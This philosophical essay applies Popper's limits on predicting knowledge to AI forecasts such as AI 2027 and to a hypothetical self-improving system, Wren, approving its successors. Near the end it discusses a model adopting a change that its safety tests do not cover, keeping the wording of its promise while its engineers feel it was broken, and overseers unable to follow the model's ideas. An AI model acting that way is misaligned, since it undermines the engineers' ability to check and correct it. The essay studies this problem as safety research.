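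Rosenberg (1993), in *Scientific innovation and the limits of social scientific prediction*, holds that a claim adds to scientific knowledge only if it passes tests of prediction. By that standard, social scientists could hardly add to knowledge at all if they could predict nothing that new ideas might affect.

Popper's argument also contains a weak historicism. He has to assume that knowledge will keep growing and that it will keep influencing history as much as it has so far. This second assumption is much vaguer than Marx's sequence of stages and leaves open where history is heading, but it is still a generalisation about what drives events.

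### Laws and trends

Popper thought the historicists' central mistake was to treat trends as laws. A believer in progress, for example, sees that something has been rising and forgets to ask what has kept it rising. He joked that the poverty of historicism is a poverty of imagination, because the historicist "cannot imagine a change in the conditions of change".

Masrani uses this distinction between laws and trends against forecasts about AI in his blog, vmasrani. Laws hold everywhere and always, so astronomers can say that Halley's Comet will return in 2061, but trends stop. If a child is one foot tall at age one and two feet tall at two, it doesn't follow that she will be fifty feet tall at fifty. Masrani thinks that people who expect superintelligence reason the same way when they treat each language model as a step towards it. He objects to carrying extrapolation arbitrarily far, not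 to all extrapolation.

The history of computer chips supports both sides. In 1975 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would soon be doubling about every two years. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and Apple's M1 chip, in 2020, had 16 billion. That is almost 23 doublings in 49 years, or one every 26 months. To keep up this pace, engineers had to replace aluminium wiring with copper, build transistors that stand up from the chip's surface like fins, and print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Moore had described none of these changes, yet his trend lasted for decades. Chip companies also helped sustain the trend by using it as a target, which made the forecast partly self-fulfilling.

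Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, rose quickly over much of the same period. Around 2005 it almost stopped rising, because faster chips were getting too hot. A forecaster in 2000 who extended both curves would have been right about the other one but badly wrong about clock speed. To know which curve would continue, she would have needed to understand heat and electrical leakage in very small transistors. So a trend is most useful to someone who knows what sustains it, which is roughly what Popper said.

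Max Daniel, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, had argued that forecasts about AI and about climate differ only in degree. Masrani replied that they differ in kind, because climate scientists rely on laws of physics and AI forecasters rely on trends. But those laws only let us calculate how much the earth will warm for a given amount of carbon dioxide in the air. How much the air will contain in 2100 depends on what people learn about batteries, solar panels, nuclear power and carbon capture, and on whether they use it. In its 2021 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave best estimates of 1.4°C to 4.4°C of warming by the end of the century, depending on the emissions scenario. Most of that three-degree gap comes from differences in what people might do.

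Masrani partly concedes this in an appendix, where he follows the statistician Nate Silver in doubting climate forecasts for eighty or a hundred years ahead. He does trust the findings that the greenhouse effect exists and that more greenhouse gas will add to it. Daniel's comparison therefore still holds for the forecasts that governments use to plan sea walls and power grids. Daniel also remarked that predicting the warming by 2100 is of little use if a misaligned AI kills everyone in 2050. Anyone who unconditionally forecasts the temperature in 2100 is making an assumption about AI, intentionally or not.

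Still, Masrani is right that AI forecasters have less physics to rely on. Daniel gave the example that if Moore's law continued, one could buy as much computing power as a human brain has for a certain sum by a certain year. Popper allowed conditional predictions like this. But once we grant the trend, the rest is arithmetic, and the prediction leaves open what anyone could do with that much computing power. A climate scientist who says that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the earth by about three degrees is linking two different things, and she has physical reasons for the link.

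One of Masrani's own examples shows how easily a reader can miss a condition. He lists *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study, among cases of people mistaking trends for laws. As he quotes it, the study concluded that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years if nothing changed, and that people could change the trends and avoid a collapse. Its computer model may have been poor, but its conclusion was conditional, and the hundred years run until 2072.

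### The far future

Masrani's real target was longtermism, the view that we should judge what we do now mainly by its effects on the very distant future. He compares it to the Marxist trap that Popper described, in which people believe that a wonderful future is coming and that every delay means more deaths, so helping it arrive safely seems to matter more than any present suffering. He quotes the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who wants humanity to secure itself against extinction first and then think at length about what future it wants. Ord writes that starting to think about this now would do no harm but is less urgent.

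The comparison fails in an important respect, because Popper's communists believed that socialism was bound to come, while Ord worries that people may wipe themselves out before the good future arrives. He therefore needs no law of history, and speaks of maximising "our chance of success". But the moral worry doesn't depend on inevitability, since even a small chance of an enormous future could lead people to neglect the living.

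Masrani's objection to the numbers is stronger. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill multiply the number of centuries humanity might last by the number of lives in each. If people stay on earth, the result is 10⁴ × 10¹⁰ = 10¹⁴ future lives. If digital minds spread through the Milky Way, it is 10¹¹ × 10³⁴ = 10⁴⁵. Masrani calls this extrapolating a trend, which isn't quite right, because nobody has observed a trend in digital minds. Each figure is the number of lives there would be in one scenario, and the difficulty is judging how likely each scenario is. Over billions of years, u in the earlier calculation must be close to 1, which makes the range of reasonable probabilities so wide that multiplying by 10⁴⁵ can justify almost anything.

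People who accept this may still disagree about what to do. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper concluded that governments should reform society in small steps whose effects they can check. Macdonald points out that uncertainty about the future doesn't favour small steps unless we also think that avoiding misery matters more than pursuing happiness. Someone who put happiness first might prefer to gamble on larger changes. Similarly, some people who think AI's effects are unpredictable may want to slow it down, and others may want to build it to find out what they are.

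### Prediction and prophecy

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, David Deutsch instead distinguishes prediction from prophecy. A prediction is a conclusion about the future that follows from a good explanation, while a prophecy claims to know what nobody can know yet. An astronomer who forecasts an eclipse is making a prediction, but someone who announces what physicists will believe in 2100 is prophesying, even if she supports the claim with graphs. Deutsch counts any forecast that depends on ideas nobody has had yet as prophecy.

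Brett Hall, who admires Popper and presents a podcast about Deutsch's ideas, went further and wrote that all predictions involving people are prophecies. Masrani's *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?* defends Popper against this claim. Masrani predicts that his landlord will be upset if he stops paying rent, and he doesn't need a law of history to do so. If Hall meant that every prediction about people must be wrong, then this prediction and its opposite would both have to be wrong, which is a contradiction. Hall could reply that he meant only that such predictions are unjustified, even when they happen to come true.

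Masrani's better argument is that to test a policy, a government has to compare what happened with what it expected. If nobody could form reasonable expectations about people, no government could find out that a policy had failed. But Popper valued democracy largely because it lets people detect bad policies and remove bad rulers without violence. He even listed social regularities he thought worth testing, such as that a country cannot introduce agricultural tariffs and reduce the cost of living at the same time.

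Masrani contrasts the two kinds of forecast using two statements by Javier Milei, an economist who had just won Argentina's presidency. Milei had written that if the government lifted its currency controls without a strong boost to confidence, inflation could climb to 150 per cent, or in a worse case 450 per cent. Masrani accepts this as a conditional prediction. Milei had also written, without giving a date, that technology will bring an economic singularity after which resources will no longer be scarce. Masrani treats that as a claim about the future course of history, the kind of forecast Popper ruled out.

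Even the acceptable forecast was hard to test, because its condition was hard to check. Argentina lifted most of the controls on individuals in April 2025, and inflation fell over the following months. Milei's supporters can say that confidence had risen, so the condition did not hold.

Masrani's standard is also hard to reconcile with his writing two years earlier, when he called "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" a completely nonsensical prediction. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental tasks that people can.) By 2023 he was asking for specific events, under specific conditions, at specific times. The AGI forecast at least has a deadline, and anyone could check it given a clear definition of AGI, so it may be badly supported but it isn't nonsense.

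In discussions of AI, the singularity is a point at which machines become so much more intelligent than people that we cannot understand what comes next. Silcox, in *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity*, places it on the border between what Popper called technological prediction and what he called prophecy. Popper explained the difference with a typhoon. Saying that one is coming is prophecy, while saying how to build a shelter that will withstand it is technological prediction. Forecasting the singularity is partly technological, because people would build the machines that bring it about and engineers can say something about how to do it. But the writers who expect it also say that human reason could not follow the results, and many present it as the natural outcome of a pattern in history, which brings it closer to prophecy. Silcox concludes that imagining life among superior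 machines calls for more scepticism than even Popper recommended. That much scepticism seems right for forecasts of daily life in such a world, but less so for forecasts of whether anyone will build the machines.

### AI 2027

In April 2025 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how AI companies might automate their own research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Late that year Amaro Koberle criticized it in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, drawing on Deutsch and on a series of videos by Hall. Koberle had considered AI the greatest threat to humanity for about a decade, until Deutsch's work changed his mind. He argued that the scenario depends on forecasting the growth of knowledge, and that Popper had shown this to be impossible in principle. He also rejected the defense that only the dates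 might be wrong, because it still treats the outcome as inevitable.

One commenter answered that successful forecasters obviously exist. Another replied that no forecaster, however good, has ever predicted the content of a new scientific discovery. Both were right, because they were talking about different kinds of forecast. *AI 2027* consists mostly of occurrence and magnitude forecasts, such as when a company will automate its programming and how much faster its research will then go. The techniques it names as making this possible come from research that had already appeared. It does not claim to know the new ideas its scenario would require, so Popper's point about content doesn't refute it. Its dates could still be poorly supported, but that depends on its data and models.

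Koberle also argued that language models remix their training data and do not originate explanatory theories, and that more data will not change this. The first claim was already hard to defend when he wrote it. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced FunSearch, which pairs a language model that writes programs with another program that scores them. The researchers tried it on the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points one can choose from a certain kind of grid so that no three lie on a line. In eight dimensions the largest known set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. In 2025 a later system, AlphaEvolve, found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of AI about a year after Koberle's essay, makes his claim even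 harder to defend.

These results show that systems built on language models can produce mathematical ideas that nobody had before. Koberle could correctly reply that people had already posed the questions, and that none of the results is an explanation of nature like Darwin's theory of evolution. They don't show that a language model can come up with a theory of that kind. Someone could also call the new constructions remixes of older mathematics, but people remix in that sense too, since MacIntyre's wheel was a remix of "round" and "turn".

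Even sympathetic readers were more cautious than Koberle. Yarrow praised the essay but considered Deutsch's arguments promising conjecture that few academic philosophers had examined. Koberle agreed that all knowledge is conjectural. Another commenter, who said he had helped Deutsch with *The Beginning of Infinity*, listed his own criticisms of Deutsch's work, including one titled "The Historicism of David Deutsch".

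In the most damaging comment on Koberle's essay, a reader wrote that if prediction is impossible in principle, nobody can confidently say that a superintelligent AI won't kill everyone. The essay contains many forecasts, all of which depend on what people and machines will discover. Koberle expects AI to automate narrow tasks, to cause no long-term unemployment, and to remain a tool unless somebody makes a breakthrough in understanding minds. He also says there will be no singularity and that the future will probably be richer, healthier and safer.

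Suppose unforeseeable discoveries prevent us from knowing whether an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves far beyond human ability, will happen by 2040. Then we also cannot know that it won't happen. Uncertainty about the probability applies equally to both outcomes, because their probabilities sum to 1. If a forecaster can say only that the probability of an explosion by 2040 is between 0.36 and 0.96, then the probability of no explosion by then is between 0.04 and 0.64, which is an equally wide range.

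A sceptic can predict that something will never be built if a law of nature forbids it. The laws of thermodynamics forbid a perpetual motion machine, for example, so we can predict that nobody will build one, whatever ideas people have. But Koberle accepts that nothing in physics rules out AGI, so he can't base a prediction against it on such a law.

He could appeal instead to Deutsch's account of creativity. If creating explanations requires a kind of program that nobody understands yet, and training larger models cannot produce it, then larger models will not become creative. In Deutsch's terms this would be a prediction, not a prophecy, because it follows from an explanation. The argument is legitimate, but it does not use Popper's limit on forecasting. It depends entirely on whether the explanation is right, and the mathematical results count against at least the simpler versions of it.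 One could defend *AI 2027* in the same way, because its forecast also rests on an explanation, namely that AI systems that can do research will speed up the research that improves them.

The symmetry also doesn't protect a detailed story from criticism. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, so a critic can be fairly confident that events will not go exactly as *AI 2027* describes. She can say this without knowing anything about future discoveries, because a long story can go wrong in many ways. But this gives her no reason to rule out an intelligence explosion that comes by another route or ten years later.

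## What can a self-improving AI know in advance about its own improvements?

An AI system that works on its own successor needs forecasts about itself like the ones people made in *AI 2027*, if only to decide what to try first. How much it can foresee about a change depends on how far it has developed the idea. It could start some changes immediately if it had the computers. For others, it can describe what it is looking for but hasn't found the answer, and there are some it hasn't thought of yet.

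In a hypothetical case, a company uses a system called Wren to design and test its next model. In January, the engineers ask Wren how the successor they expect to finish in December will differ from the current version.

### Planned, specified and unconceived changes

Wren's list begins with a planned change, one it already knows how to make. It will train the successor by the same method as before, but for four times as long. The content forecast is complete because the plan already includes every idea the change needs. Whether the run happens depends mostly on whether the chips arrive and keep working, so if nine of the last ten runs finished on time, Wren might put the probability at 90 per cent. To forecast the magnitude of the improvement, it can use scaling laws, which relate a model's average error to the amount of computation used in training, though it will be less sure about any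 particular skill.

The plan does not describe what the successor will learn. Training adjusts billions of numbers called weights, and nobody knows a general way to find their final values with much less computation than the training itself. If the successor then proves a new theorem, Wren will not have foreseen the proof, even though it described the training run perfectly.

With a specified change, Wren can state the test that a solution must pass but doesn't yet have the solution. For example, one routine in the training software takes 10 milliseconds, and Wren wants a version that gives the same results in 8. It can't write out the new code in January unless it has already found it. But it can estimate its chance of success. If it has met 30 of 50 similar targets, it might start from 60 per cent. Sometimes it can rule success out. If the chip needs 9 milliseconds just to fetch the data,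 no version that fetches the same data will take 8. Logic and the hardware already determine which programs pass the test, so Wren's uncertainty is mostly the kind that logical induction deals with.

Wren can forecast the size of this improvement better than its content. If the routine takes up 30 per cent of the training time, cutting that by a fifth will shorten training by 6 per cent, whatever the new code looks like. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made one routine in the training of its Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut the training time by 1 per cent. Anyone who knew the routine's share of the total could have worked out how much a 23 per cent speedup would reduce training time before the faster version existed.

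An unconceived change is one that Wren hasn't thought of and so can't put on the list. Researchers planning a better translation program in 2010 could have listed more data and faster code. They probably wouldn't have listed attention, a method a network uses to calculate which other words matter most to the one it is processing. Dzmitry Bahdanau and two colleagues introduced it for translation in 2014, and most language models now depend on it. Attention may not count as a conceptual innovation, since researchers in 2010 could have understood a description of it if someone had given them one.

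Wren can still make estimates about unconceived changes as a group. If 4 of the last 12 changes it adopted were missing from the list it made the January before, it can expect a similar share this year. If earlier successors scored on average 6 points more than the listed changes would explain, it can add about 6 points to its forecast, with a wide margin of error. Both estimates assume that new ideas keep coming from much the same source, as the naturalist's moths did, and an idea that changed how Wren does research would make them unreliable. They also cover only abilities that already have a test.

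These labels describe what Wren knows about a change, and they go out of date. If Wren has a new idea in August, it can then add a specified or planned change to the list. A specified change may also turn out to need an idea nobody has had. Wren can give the faster routine a 60 per cent chance without knowing whether the solution will be a small adjustment or a new branch of mathematics.

### Kasparov's moves

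Wren may expect its successor to solve problems that Wren can't. Yudkowsky calls this position Vingean uncertainty, in which one cannot predict a more capable agent's particular choices but can predict something about the results. The name comes from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

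In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what he means when he says that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, plays better than an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their levels apart, and in any position he would guess the same move for both of them. His belief affects only the outcome he expects, a win for Kasparov. He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport through a strange city. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident enough of arriving to get into the car.

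*Vingean uncertainty* makes the same point with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. On every turn, a spectator assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using her probabilities. Her forecasts of the next move are therefore the same for both programs, yet she should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

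Suppose that on each turn she assigns a total probability of 2 per cent to moves that would lose the game, because she can't tell them from good ones. RandomBlue will then play a losing move 2 per cent of the time, so its chance of playing at least one over 40 turns is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 per cent. Deep Blue will avoid nearly all of these moves, since the 2 per cent reflects her ignorance about which moves are bad rather than its own.

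A commenter on Yudkowsky's post *expected creative surprises* objected that RandomBlue's human equivalent would never play a move that the spectator was sure Kasparov would avoid. That is true, but the spectator would have to be a very strong player herself to be sure about every bad move. Another commenter pointed out that an opponent who moves completely at random is also unpredictable, and that each surprise should make you more confident of beating him. The Arbital article *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that an AI less competent than people might still surprise them, just because it searches among options they rarely consider. So Wren can't infer that a successor is clever from its surprising choices. It needs separate evidence, such as a record of results.

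One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* found this unremarkable. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather. The comparison seems right, and it also shows that such forecasts hold only if the system has the means to reach its goal. On a cold enough day, the room gets colder even if the heating runs constantly.

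### Approving a successor without knowing its thoughts

The page *Vinge's Principle* on Arbital, a website Yudkowsky helped to start, applies this to agents that build other agents. Where perfect play is out of reach, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. An agent must therefore decide whether to approve a successor's design without knowing exactly what the successor will perceive, think or do. It can reason about all the successor's actions at once without naming any of them, for example by showing that the successor will take an action only after checking it in a certain way.

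A reader of the Arbital page objected that a person could predict every one of Deep Blue's moves by working through its program with pencil and paper. That is correct in principle, so the moves are unpredictable only for predictors with limited time. Popper's predictor met the same obstacle when it tried to simulate itself. Wren could trace the successor's calculations for one question, but it would get the answer no sooner than by asking the successor.

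Wren can also test the successor on thousands of tasks after training and before approving it, although it can't test every situation the successor will meet. Yampolskiy (2019) offers a proof that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system. Both adverbs are needed, because even a weak chess player can guess that Deep Blue will take an undefended queen.

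Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares addressed this problem in a 2015 paper for MIRI, the research organisation behind logical induction. They called reasoning about one's smarter successors Vingean reflection. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), they wanted a theory of how an agent can do this reliably while reasoning about the successor only abstractly. People already do it informally, and *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue's programmers, who could not predict its games but knew how it searched through possible moves, and so had good reason to believe it was trying to win.

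Fallenstein and Soares argued that the usual model of a rational agent, which maximises expected utility, does not help with this problem because it normally assumes a perfect Bayesian, who would already know what the successor's program would do. They instead studied agents that rely on formal proofs, while granting that no real system is likely to base all its behaviour on proofs.

Those agents run into what *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* calls the Löbian obstacle. Wren would like to reason that the successor thinks much as Wren does, that Wren's own reasoning is sound, and that the successor's is therefore sound too. Suppose both of them accept whatever they can prove in a formal system T. To trust the successor's proofs in general, Wren has to prove in T, for every statement S, that

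if T proves S, then S is true.

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a system like T can prove this sentence only for statements S that it can already prove. If Wren could justify general trust in T by proving the sentence within T for every S, including "1 = 2", then T would prove that 1 = 2 and would be worthless.

Wren could get around this by giving its successor a weaker system that Wren can prove sound. But the successor would then have to give its own successor a still weaker system, so the reasoners would get weaker with each improvement. The agenda reports partial solutions, but also that some of the same difficulties reappear when early probabilistic logics replace strict proof. Logical induction, published the following year, did better by letting a reasoner place a good deal of trust in its own later probabilities. The obstacle therefore rules out one kind of certainty,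 but Wren can still have good grounds for confidence, much as engineers trust a bridge without a proof that the laws of mechanics are consistent.

### Where research differs from chess

Yudkowsky says he knows what Kasparov wants only "within the confines of the chess board". Yudkowsky (2015) similarly says in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but she knows it won't reach out and knock the board over. The rules of chess limit the program's moves and define winning in advance, while research has no such rules.

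A spectator who knows only the rules of chess can list the legal moves. If there are 20, she can give each a 5 per cent chance of being played, and over many turns those probabilities will match the results. Wren can't do the same for the ideas its successor might have, because it has no list of them. A commenter on *expected creative surprises* argued that a vastly improved AI would give meaningful probabilities to concepts that people cannot conceive of.

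This matters less than it seems if the goal stays fixed. Yudkowsky can predict that Kasparov will win without listing his moves, and Wren can predict a score on an existing test without listing the ideas that will produce it. However, Yudkowsky relies on Kasparov's record against other grandmasters, and in January the successor has no record. Wren has to argue from earlier versions, which may have differed from the successor in ways that matter.

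Chess also guarantees that one player can force a win or both can force a draw, whereas a research problem may have no solution. The friend driving to the airport knows that a road leads there. If Wren asks its successor for a training method that needs a thousandth of the data, such a method may not exist, however intelligent the successor is. A forecast of success depends on both the solver's ability and the problem's difficulty, and for unsolved problems the difficulty is often the larger unknown.

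The biggest difference is that a scientific discovery can change the goal, by showing that people had misunderstood what they were asking for. Discoveries in chess have never changed what counts as checkmate. The MIRI agenda gives the example of a system whose task is to produce diamond, which its designers have defined as a certain arrangement of atoms. If the system later replaces its atomic model of the world with quantum physics, it has to work out which patterns in the new model count as the atoms in the old definition.

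Chemists once had to settle a similar question. They used to identify an element partly by its atomic weight. In 1914 the American chemist Theodore Richards found that lead from uranium ores was measurably lighter than ordinary lead, although the two behaved alike in chemical reactions. A merchant who had promised in 1900 to sell only lead of the standard atomic weight would have had to decide whether selling the lighter metal broke the promise. Chemists came to define an element by the charge of its nucleus instead, and by that definition both metals are lead.

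### Surprise as a measurement

In Popper's claim that people cannot foresee what they will discover tomorrow, a discovery is either foreseen or not. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) treats predictability as a matter of degree. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, consider a system that produces a series of artifacts, such as designs, proofs or strategies, and an observer who tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts, and let E stand for the average. They call the system open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions.

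- Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. If the observer stops learning at t, something harder to predict is always on its way.
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the series always helps the observer to predict what comes later.

Learnability separates discoveries from noise. An observer can't predict random static on a television, but her error stops growing once she has learned that every pattern is equally likely. If somebody keeps switching the set to arbitrary new channels, each one surprises her, but the earlier channels don't help her predict the next. The discoveries of a good research laboratory are both surprising and learnable. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder, but each makes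 more sense to someone who has read what came before.

Hughes and colleagues allow a system to be its own observer, so the engineers could apply the definition to Wren. They keep a frozen copy of Wren from January. Each time the working version adopts a change, they measure how surprising a short description of the change is to the frozen copy. This is easy if Wren is a language model, because a language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability. A text with probability 1/2ⁿ carries n bits of surprise. Suppose that, for descriptions of equal length, the January copy gives 300 bits for a change in March and 500 for one in November, while a copy from October gives only 200 bits for the November change. Then Wren's changes are becoming harder to predict from January, and learning about the earlier changes makes the later ones easier to predict.

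On this scale, a full content forecast made with certainty leaves no surprise. A forecaster who has part of the idea will be surprised by fewer bits than one who has none of it. The engineers might also find that the January copy's surprise had stopped growing by June, which Popper's argument doesn't predict. Wren would then no longer be open-ended for that observer. A real example is AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated world. Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended with a horizon of about one month, because its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training.

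The measurement has weaknesses. The number of bits depends partly on wording, so a dull change in an odd style could look like a breakthrough. Nobody can check a condition about every future artifact in finite time. An error that went from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75, always rising but never reaching 2, would also satisfy the novelty condition, though such bounded growth hardly amounts to endless invention. The result also depends on the observer. Someone who knew perfect play in Go would never find a new strategy from DeepMind's Go programs novel, just as a teacher can foresee what a pupil will learn.

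*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) applies the definition to agents built on language models and treats open-endedness as a matter of degree. Experiments on such agents have mostly measured whether they keep producing anything new, which is related to open-endedness but simpler. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), researchers let an agent choose its own goals and found that it kept setting itself the same tasks.

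In a larger test, *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) had three copies of a language model talk to one another for 1,000 rounds with no set topic, and repeated this three times for each of five models. The conversations' vocabulary kept growing, but their meaning soon stopped moving away from where it started. On a scale where 0 means the same in meaning and 1 means unrelated, the last 500 rounds were on average only 0.19 from the first ten. When the researchers made word choice more random, one model used 36 times as many different words, but its range of meaning shrank. None of the 13 remedies they tried reliably helped.

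They could even forecast roughly where each conversation would settle from its first 50 rounds. The average error of 0.06 was fairly large compared with distances of about 0.19, but this is still a forecast of magnitude for conversations that had not yet taken place. Systems built on language models, such as FunSearch, have discovered new results in pure mathematics, so the experiment doesn't show that language models can't have new ideas. The models in this experiment had no problem to solve and no outside information, whereas Wren has a target and a clock it can use to check whether the new routine is faster.

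In *TerraLingua* (2026), language-model agents lived in a simulated world where they could leave texts and other artifacts for one another. In some versions of the world, the agents produced more novel artifacts, but these were simpler and the agents seldom built on them. Artifacts scored 0.73 for complexity when the agents were encouraged to be creative and 0.60 when making an artifact had a cost, although the rate of novelty was higher when there was a cost. *TerraLingua* concludes that novelty counts as open-endedness only if the artifacts also grow more complex and build on earlier ones.

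Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object to the Hughes definition itself. A system can go on producing novel and learnable things without getting any better at anything. They propose to measure how much useful information an agent needs in order to reach a given level of reward, and they call this amount the bit-equivalent:

B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) for which the expected reward of A is at least ρ

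Here θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, A for the agent's choice, and I(θ; A) for how much information the choice carries about those facts. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep its average bit-equivalent growing in proportion to time.

Most standard test problems fail this condition. If an agent has to find the best of eight slot machines, 3 bits are enough to identify any of them, however much it pays. Measuring one machine's payout to a million decimal places would give the agent much more information, but that information would be no more useful.

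Zhu and Van Roy then construct a problem that passes. It has an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value drawn from a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. On each turn, the agent chooses which switches to turn on and receives a reward equal to the sum of their values plus some noise. Most switches have negative values, so the agent can keep increasing its reward only by finding more of the positive ones.

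This example shows that an agent can predict how much its discoveries will be worth without knowing what they will be, even in an open-ended environment. About 16 per cent of the bell curve lies above zero, so the agent can expect about 159 of the next 1,000 switches to be worth turning on, though it can't tell which ones before testing them. The average gain per switch is about 0.083, counting harmful switches as zero because the agent will leave them off. It can therefore expect a total gain of about 83 once it knows the switches' values. But it can make this forecast only because it knows the bell curve and everything new it meets is another switch. Wren has no such curve for changes it has not yet thought of.

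### What Wren can promise

In January, Wren can promise how it will treat new ideas, but not whether the successor will contain a particular idea that Wren hasn't had yet. For instance, it could promise to reject any change that makes the successor fail any of 5,000 safety tests that the present version passes. Because Wren already has this rule, it can state the rule in full, and the engineers can inspect it.

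In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, the Harvard computer scientist Nada Amin proposes a strict rule for programs that modify themselves, under which every modification must come with a proof. This makes it possible to prove things about the system even though its code keeps changing. For example, if the first version never writes to files outside a certain folder, and each modification comes with a proof that this will stay true, then it holds for every later version, even if nobody knows beforehand what the modifications will be. The proofs must also cover the rule itself. Otherwise the program could adopt an otherwise harmless change that removed the proof checker, and the next change would go unchecked.

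Such a proof needs an exact statement of what must stay true. Engineers can define "writes outside this folder" exactly, but not "gives honest advice", so they have to rely on tests for that. The risk that the tests miss a problem accumulates over many changes. Suppose each adopted change has an independent 1 per cent chance of making the advice less honest without any test showing it. Wren can then be 99 per cent sure about the next version, but the chance that 100 changes all leave the advice as honest as before is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

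Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* describes the problem of keeping the same goal through many modifications. New ideas make this harder when they affect the standard itself. Suppose the engineers wrote the 5,000 tests for a model that answers one question at a time. In August Wren finds a way to make the successor work as a thousand cooperating copies. Each copy might pass every test, but none of the tests covers what the copies do together. If Wren adopted the change, it would keep the exact wording of its promise, but the engineers might feel that Wren had broken it.

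Wren could reduce this risk by also promising to consult the engineers whenever a new idea gives it reason to doubt the tests. It can make this promise in January too, because it doesn't have to say what the idea will be. But to keep the promise, Wren has to notice that the tests no longer fit, and the engineers have to understand what it tells them. Hughes and colleagues point out that people cannot give a system informed guidance once they can no longer follow its output. Engineers who couldn't follow the idea could still reject it, but they would be judging Wren's summary rather than the idea itself.

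## Must an AI foresee its discoveries in order to keep improving?

Wren cannot list in January every idea it will have by December, but it may be able to keep improving anyway. Popper thought that knowledge grows without foresight, because people propose theories and then eliminate the bad ones. In 1960 the American psychologist Donald Campbell called this process "blind variation and selective retention". A trial is blind, in his sense, if nobody knows beforehand whether it will succeed, but it need not be random. A thief who tries a combination lock at 000, 001, 002 and so on is making blind trials, because he doesn't know which number will open it.

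Campbell accepted that people usually have some idea of where to look, but he thought this guidance comes from earlier trials. Beyond it, he thought, people can only try things and see what works. A thief who knew which number would open a lock would have nothing left to find out, which is nearly Popper's point about prediction. In *Variations in Variation and Selection*, Bickhard and Campbell apply the idea of trial and error beyond biology, to almost any case in which one thing comes to fit another.

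Critics have objected that experts don't search blindly. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, answers by making blindness a matter of degree. He describes an idea by the chance that the person thinks of it at the outset (p), how useful it turns out to be (u), and how much the person knows beforehand about its usefulness (v). Its creativity is (1 − p) × u × (1 − v). A fully useful idea (u = 1) with p = 0.1 and v = 0.2 scores 0.72, while one that the person was certain to have and knew would work scores 0. Foresight reduces creativity by definition on this measure, so the formula can't show that discoveries are unforeseen. It does help describe language models, whose suggestions are much better than random but often fail.

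### Proof before change

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a machine that changes itself only when it knows that the change will pay. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes it roughly as follows:

1. The machine starts with a program for its ordinary work, which may be a poor one, and another program that searches for proofs.
2. Its designers supply axioms that describe its hardware, its own starting code, what they know of its surroundings, and its utility, usually the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life.
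3. The proof searcher tries out small programs that write proofs, and gives most of its time to the shortest.
4. It looks for a piece of new code together with a proof that switching to this code now gives higher utility than leaving the machine as it is.
5. When it finds such a pair, it runs the new code, which may rewrite anything, including the proof searcher.

Even this machine doesn't foresee its discoveries. It finds new code by trying one possibility after another, much like the thief. It does have to determine in advance whether code it has already found will be an improvement, but Popper's argument doesn't rule that out, because it concerns only ideas that nobody has had yet.

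The proof in step 4 also shows that switching now is better than waiting for whatever the search might find later, because a machine that doesn't switch keeps searching. The machine may be able to prove this without knowing what the search would find. For example, if the new code carries out the same search in half the time, it will find anything the old code would have found, only sooner. Schmidhuber makes a similar point about doubling the speed of one subroutine, which is clearly worth the short time the change takes to install, whatever the exact gain.

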